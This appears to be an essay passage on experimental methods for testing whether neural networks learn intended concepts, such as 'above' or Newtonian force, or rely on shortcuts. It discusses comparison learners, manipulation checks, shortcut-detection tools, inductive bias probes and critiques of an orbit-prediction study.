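Repeating the training hundreds of times is expensive for larger models. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a Transformer to predict planetary orbits, which took days on eight high-end processors. At two days each, 360 such runs would take about 138,000 processor-hours. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026), which tests how vision-language models learn new words for objects, began with a plan to train a model from scratch, but the researchers found this hard on an academic budget. A tester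 with less money can start with two copies per condition and add more where the copies disagree or the scores change sharply.

Reporting the whole grid can show how one assumption trades off against another. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trained small Transformers on sine waves whose heights they had divided into *V* bins, and measured how well the networks learned which bins lie close together. Across 25 combinations of *V* and the amount of training data *D*, the shortfall from a perfect map was about

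0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins therefore required about 2.2 times as much data. In larger experiments, adding data helped less and less, so a smooth curve may not predict results well outside the range it was fitted to.

### A learner that sees as well as the network

A low score at 99 percent could mean that the network doesn't use "above", or that it uses colour sensibly when the positions are hard to make out. To tell these apart, the tester gives the same training data to a comparison learner, a simple system known to use the concept.

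Here the learner measures the vertical gap between the two shapes, with a random error whose standard deviation is *σ* pixels. It also counts how often the upper shape is red. If all gaps are about equally likely beforehand, a measured gap *m* has the right sign with probability Φ(*m*/*σ*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When position and colour conflict, the learner should go by position if

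Φ(*m*/*σ*) > *p*,

where *p* is the share of training pictures in which the upper shape was red.

The tester sets *σ* using the networks trained at 50 percent, where colour is no help. If these networks are right about 84 percent of the time when the shapes are one pixel apart, *σ* is one pixel. The learner then follows colour only when the measured gap is below 1.3 pixels if *p* is 90 percent, or below 2.3 pixels if *p* is 99 percent. When *p* is 100 percent, it always follows colour unless its designer adds an imaginary counterexample. Adding one counterexample to 10,000 pictures sets the limit at 3.7 pixels.

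This gives a much more precise prediction than an average score does. With *p* at 99 percent and a true gap of one pixel, the comparison learner gets only about 9 percent of the conflicting pictures right, so failing on them should not count against a network. With a gap of ten pixels, the comparison learner gets nearly all of them right. A network that still follows colour at ten pixels relies on it more than the evidence warrants, and the difference between its score and the comparison learner's measures the excess.

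### Did the network pick up the colour?

Suppose the networks trained at 99 percent label all the test pictures correctly. They may have avoided the shortcut even though training favored it, or training may never have favored it. Psychologists distinguish such cases with a manipulation check, which tests whether the experimenter's manipulation had any effect.

In this design, the networks trained at 100 percent are the control. If they also answer by position, that shows something about their inductive bias, but the other networks' success is then not evidence that those networks learned from the counterexamples. The tester could make the colours brighter or the shapes larger until the networks trained at 100 percent follow colour, and then repeat the experiment.

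Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, came across this problem with a well-known dataset in which water birds usually appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. They wanted to know whether removing certain internal features would make a classifier less dependent on the background. Their score was

(accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with unbiased training − original accuracy).

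The three vision models they used did not seem to learn the link with the background. Biased and unbiased training therefore gave almost the same accuracy, so the denominator was close to zero. If the two accuracies were 90 and 91 percent, a chance change of one point after the removal would move the score from 0 to 100 or −100 percent. Dhimoila and colleagues left the measure out of their final evaluation. They could not explain why the models did not rely on the background, although other researchers have found that backgrounds mislead bird classifiers.

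### What each result would mean

| Result on clearly separated shapes | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| Network and comparison learner both fail | The training data or the test did not give a competent learner enough to go on. There is no verdict on the network. |
| Only the network fails | The network uses "above" less than its data and eyesight would allow. If it succeeds at 50 percent, it can learn the task but prefers colour. |
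| Only the network succeeds | The network has a helpful bias that the comparison learner lacks, or it has found a cue that the tester overlooked. |
| Both succeed | The network's answers follow position across the changes tested. New shapes and interventions are the next step. |
| The network succeeds only with varied data | This kind of network can learn "above". The copies trained on little variety did not, and their failure stands. |
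| Only some copies succeed | The training can produce the concept but doesn't do so reliably. Each copy needs its own verdict. |

For the row on varied data, it helps to test more than two levels of variety, because the change can be abrupt. According to *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026), Kawata and colleagues found a sharp transition in Transformers between a shortcut based on position in the sequence and a more general lookup by content. Low variety favoured the shortcut. Someone who tested only on one side of such a transition would see no change as variety increased.

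A success also needs checking. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) trained four copies of each agent on three simple control tasks, such as swinging a pole upright on a moving cart. Each agent had an internal model that predicted the effects of its actions. The researchers compared these predictions with those of a network that received the true physical state and a baseline that assumed nothing would change. Agents that saw only pixels could earn high rewards even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps.

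Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the parts of one agent that had learned which actions and situations were good, then planned using only its predictions. Its reward dropped sharply on two of the three tasks because the removed parts had been making up for a poor internal model. In a separate simulation, they added noise to the predictions of a perfect model, and the reward fell. Probes, which look for information inside the system, would have missed this fault because they still recovered the physical state perfectly.

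### Finding shortcuts nobody planted

The colour test works because the tester knows about the colour. In a real dataset, somebody first has to find the shortcuts. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this search for text. Its main example is a dataset of sentence pairs for natural language inference, in which the word "never" is a sign of contradiction. That pattern in the data doesn't by itself show that a model uses the word.

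UNMASK works in several steps:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. The program runs these rules on 5,000 examples and keeps those that go with a particular label in one part of the data and again in another.
3. It looks at examples where the pattern is present but the label is a different one. If the classifier still gives the associated label unusually often, the pattern goes on to the last step.
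4. A language model edits the pattern out while trying to preserve the meaning. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls reliably, by more than a small margin, the classifier relied on the pattern.

The program found ten patterns in the sentence pairs. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although the odds of a particular label were ten times higher when it was present. Checking the dataset for correlations would have wrongly suggested that they did.

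As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava ran the program on film reviews, where words like "terrible" go with a label because they express the sentiment that the label records. The program found patterns that predicted the labels, but BERT relied on none of the 13 that the program could test. The researchers take this as a sign that the last step works. But an edit that preserves the sentiment may replace "terrible" with "awful", so the result shows only that BERT can handle such rewording, and it may still rely on words like these.

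The edits are also imperfect, and only 94 of 100 accepted edits that were checked preserved the correct label. If a text contained several patterns, the program usually removed them together, so the effect it reports for each is an upper limit. The program can also find only patterns that somebody could write as code. On comments labelled for toxicity, its patterns covered six of the eight groups of people that the dataset tracks, but missed the other two, men and women. A simple search for telltale words found only insults and none of the groups.

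The "above" pictures are computer-generated, so a tester could apply the same idea to the description of each scene. A rule such as "the outlined shape is larger" is easy to run on a list of positions, sizes and colours. For ordinary images, Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, propose describing each picture as a weighted sum of simple elements, such as edges at particular angles. If element *d* has weight *α* in picture *x*, one measure of its contribution to the classifier's output *f* is

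*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *αd*).

Removing the elements associated with an artifact can reportedly stop a classifier from using it. This method is better suited to a watermark or a patch of colour than to a relation such as "above", which isn't located in any one element.

### Teaching the network something new

Another approach is to give a trained network a small new task and see how it generalises. Vafa and colleagues call this an inductive bias probe. If the network relies on some underlying state, such as the position of the pieces on a board, it should generalise from a few new examples according to that state.

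One of their tests uses sequences of steps to the left or right along a line with five positions. Here the state is the walker's current position. The tester assigns each position a 0 or a 1 at random, fine-tunes the network on 100 examples labelled in this way, and records its answers to other sequences. After repeating this with 100 different datasets, the tester calculates

respect for state = P(same answer | same state)

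distinction of states = 1 − P(same answer | different states).

Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that always gave the same answer would score perfectly on the first measure and very poorly on the second.

The trained Transformer always chose a legal next step, but scored only 0.48 for respect and 0.68 for distinction. On the board game Othello, where nearly all its moves were legal, it scored 0.70 and 0.62. A Transformer with random starting weights scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same small tasks, so learning the game had not made the network any more likely to generalise by board position. The trained network tended to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves, because its original training only required it to tell boards apart when their legal next moves differed.

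A tester could apply this to "above" by drawing three shapes instead of two and labelling each of their six possible vertical orders 0 or 1 at random. A network that represents vertical order should give the same answer for pictures with the same order, whatever the shapes' colours.

The scores also depend on how many fine-tuning examples the tester chooses. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the Othello Transformer on 10 examples instead of 100, respect rose to 0.86 and distinction fell to 0.36. With 500 examples, respect was 0.58 and distinction was 0.85. A single pair of scores would therefore be a poor summary of the network's inductive bias.

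### Planets without gravity

The best-known result of this method concerns gravity. Vafa and colleagues trained a Transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around stars. It predicted the next positions almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet, which according to Newton's law is

*F* = *G m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant.

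The network, given 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system, predicted the rest badly. In a larger experiment, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on 9,000 simulated systems and used a program to find a formula that matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of test systems, and all five were nonsense. One formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)) and ignored distance. For a comparison learner, which predicted each force from the two most similar known cases, the program found Newton's law all five times.

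That learner had an advantage because it received the true masses, positions and velocities. The Transformer saw only positions, from which a planet's mass is hard to infer because it hardly affects the planet's path around a much heavier star. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two labelled points from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a version on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and it still didn't arrive at Newton's law. The missing information about mass is therefore unlikely to explain the whole failure, but a comparison learner given only positions would have been fairer.

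Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues object that the fine-tuning destroyed what it was supposed to measure. In *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), they repeated the experiment and fitted a linear probe to the Transformer without changing its weights. On test systems outside the range of the training data, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. The correlation was 0.45 for the same probe on the raw positions and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network. Fine-tuning had made the planet's speed and distance harder to read from the network's internal states.

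One proposed explanation for much of the failure is that the fine-tuning data was too narrow, since every star had the same mass. That applies to the experiment on our own solar system, but it can't be the whole explanation. The stars in the 9,000 simulated systems ranged from half to five times the mass of the sun, and the formulas were still wrong.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. Internò and colleagues found this with simulated supernovas, which their networks had never learned to predict well. A linear probe for the energy of the gas correctly failed, with an average error of 140 percent. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18 percent by teaching the network the task.

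The probe and the inductive bias test measure slightly different things, though. The usual controls for probes can't show that a network uses what the probe finds, so the Transformer may have contained enough information to work out the force without having any tendency to use it in a new task. Vafa and colleagues were interested in that tendency, and their result is still good evidence that this network, adapted in this way, didn't generalise according to Newton's law.

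Liu and colleagues raise a different objection, to the original training. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the network had to learn from scratch that neighbouring bins are close together. It learned this only roughly, which makes it hard to calculate a distance, let alone a force. Vafa and colleagues had tried continuous coordinates but found they worked less well. Liu and colleagues found the same with large training sets, until they added noise to the inputs during training. With the noise, continuous coordinates did better than bins at every training set size they tried.

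Even then, the network's internal states did not give the force precisely if it could see 100 earlier positions. They did encode the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, which is how Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton. When the network could see only two positions, the force became almost perfectly readable and the ellipse less so. This makes sense, because over a short time step Δ*t* the next position is approximately

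2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (Δ*t*)² × (acceleration),

and the acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that sees only two positions has to calculate something like this. One that sees 100 can fit an ellipse, and in these experiments its predictions were more accurate.

The second network would fail a test for Newton's concept of force, even though it has a good way of describing orbits. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires the tester to specify a world model in advance. The objections show that their Transformer's failure is weak evidence about Transformers in general, because changes to the input format and the number of visible positions produced networks with very different internal states. They don't show that this Transformer understood gravity.

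### When the training data are unknown

Nobody outside the company that trained a large model can repeat its pretraining with fewer red objects. An outside tester can still write down the rival rules, build minimal pairs, use novel words or shapes, and give the same task to people. If the weights are public, the tester can also change the model's internal states, fine-tune it on data with known correlations, and compare it with an untrained copy.

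A tester can control the examples in a closed model's prompt. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* used 16 examples in which two features always agreed, followed by 1,200 test cases in which they disagreed. In a test of the concept "above", the examples would be pictures in which the upper shape is always red. The tester could then add counterexamples and count how many it takes to change the model's answers, much as inoculation does in fine-tuning.

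Explanations may also help. One of the GPT-3 models in that 2023 experiment followed the less usual feature only 30.5 percent of the time. Examples that showed which feature was intended raised this by 21 percentage points, and adding a short explanation to each example raised it by 34.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small version of the orbit test on three leading models from mid-2025. Each prompt gave 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, but didn't say that these numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The models had learned Newton's law from their training text, so they may have failed because they didn't identify the numbers as forces. A second prompt that said what the numbers were would have tested this.

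None of these steps shows how strong a correlation was in the pretraining data or how often the model has seen similar material. The result therefore applies only to the model tested and the range of prompts tried.

### What remains

Complete control over the training wouldn't remove every assumption either. The four kinds of "above" picture allow 16 patterns of answers, and the tester predicted five of them. Many unforeseen rules could produce the same pattern as the right one. For example, the network might compare the lower edges of the shapes instead of their centres. The two rules give the same answer when the shapes are equally tall, but their answers can differ when one shape is taller than the other.

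More training runs can't determine which of those rules is correct, because that depends on what the tester means by "above". People may disagree about a tall shape whose centre is higher than the other shape's but whose bottom edge is lower. The tester could ask people and count only the pictures they agree on, or accept both rules. Somebody also has to decide whether the comparison learner should allow for a counterexample it has never seen, and at 100 percent correlation that decision determines whether it passes.
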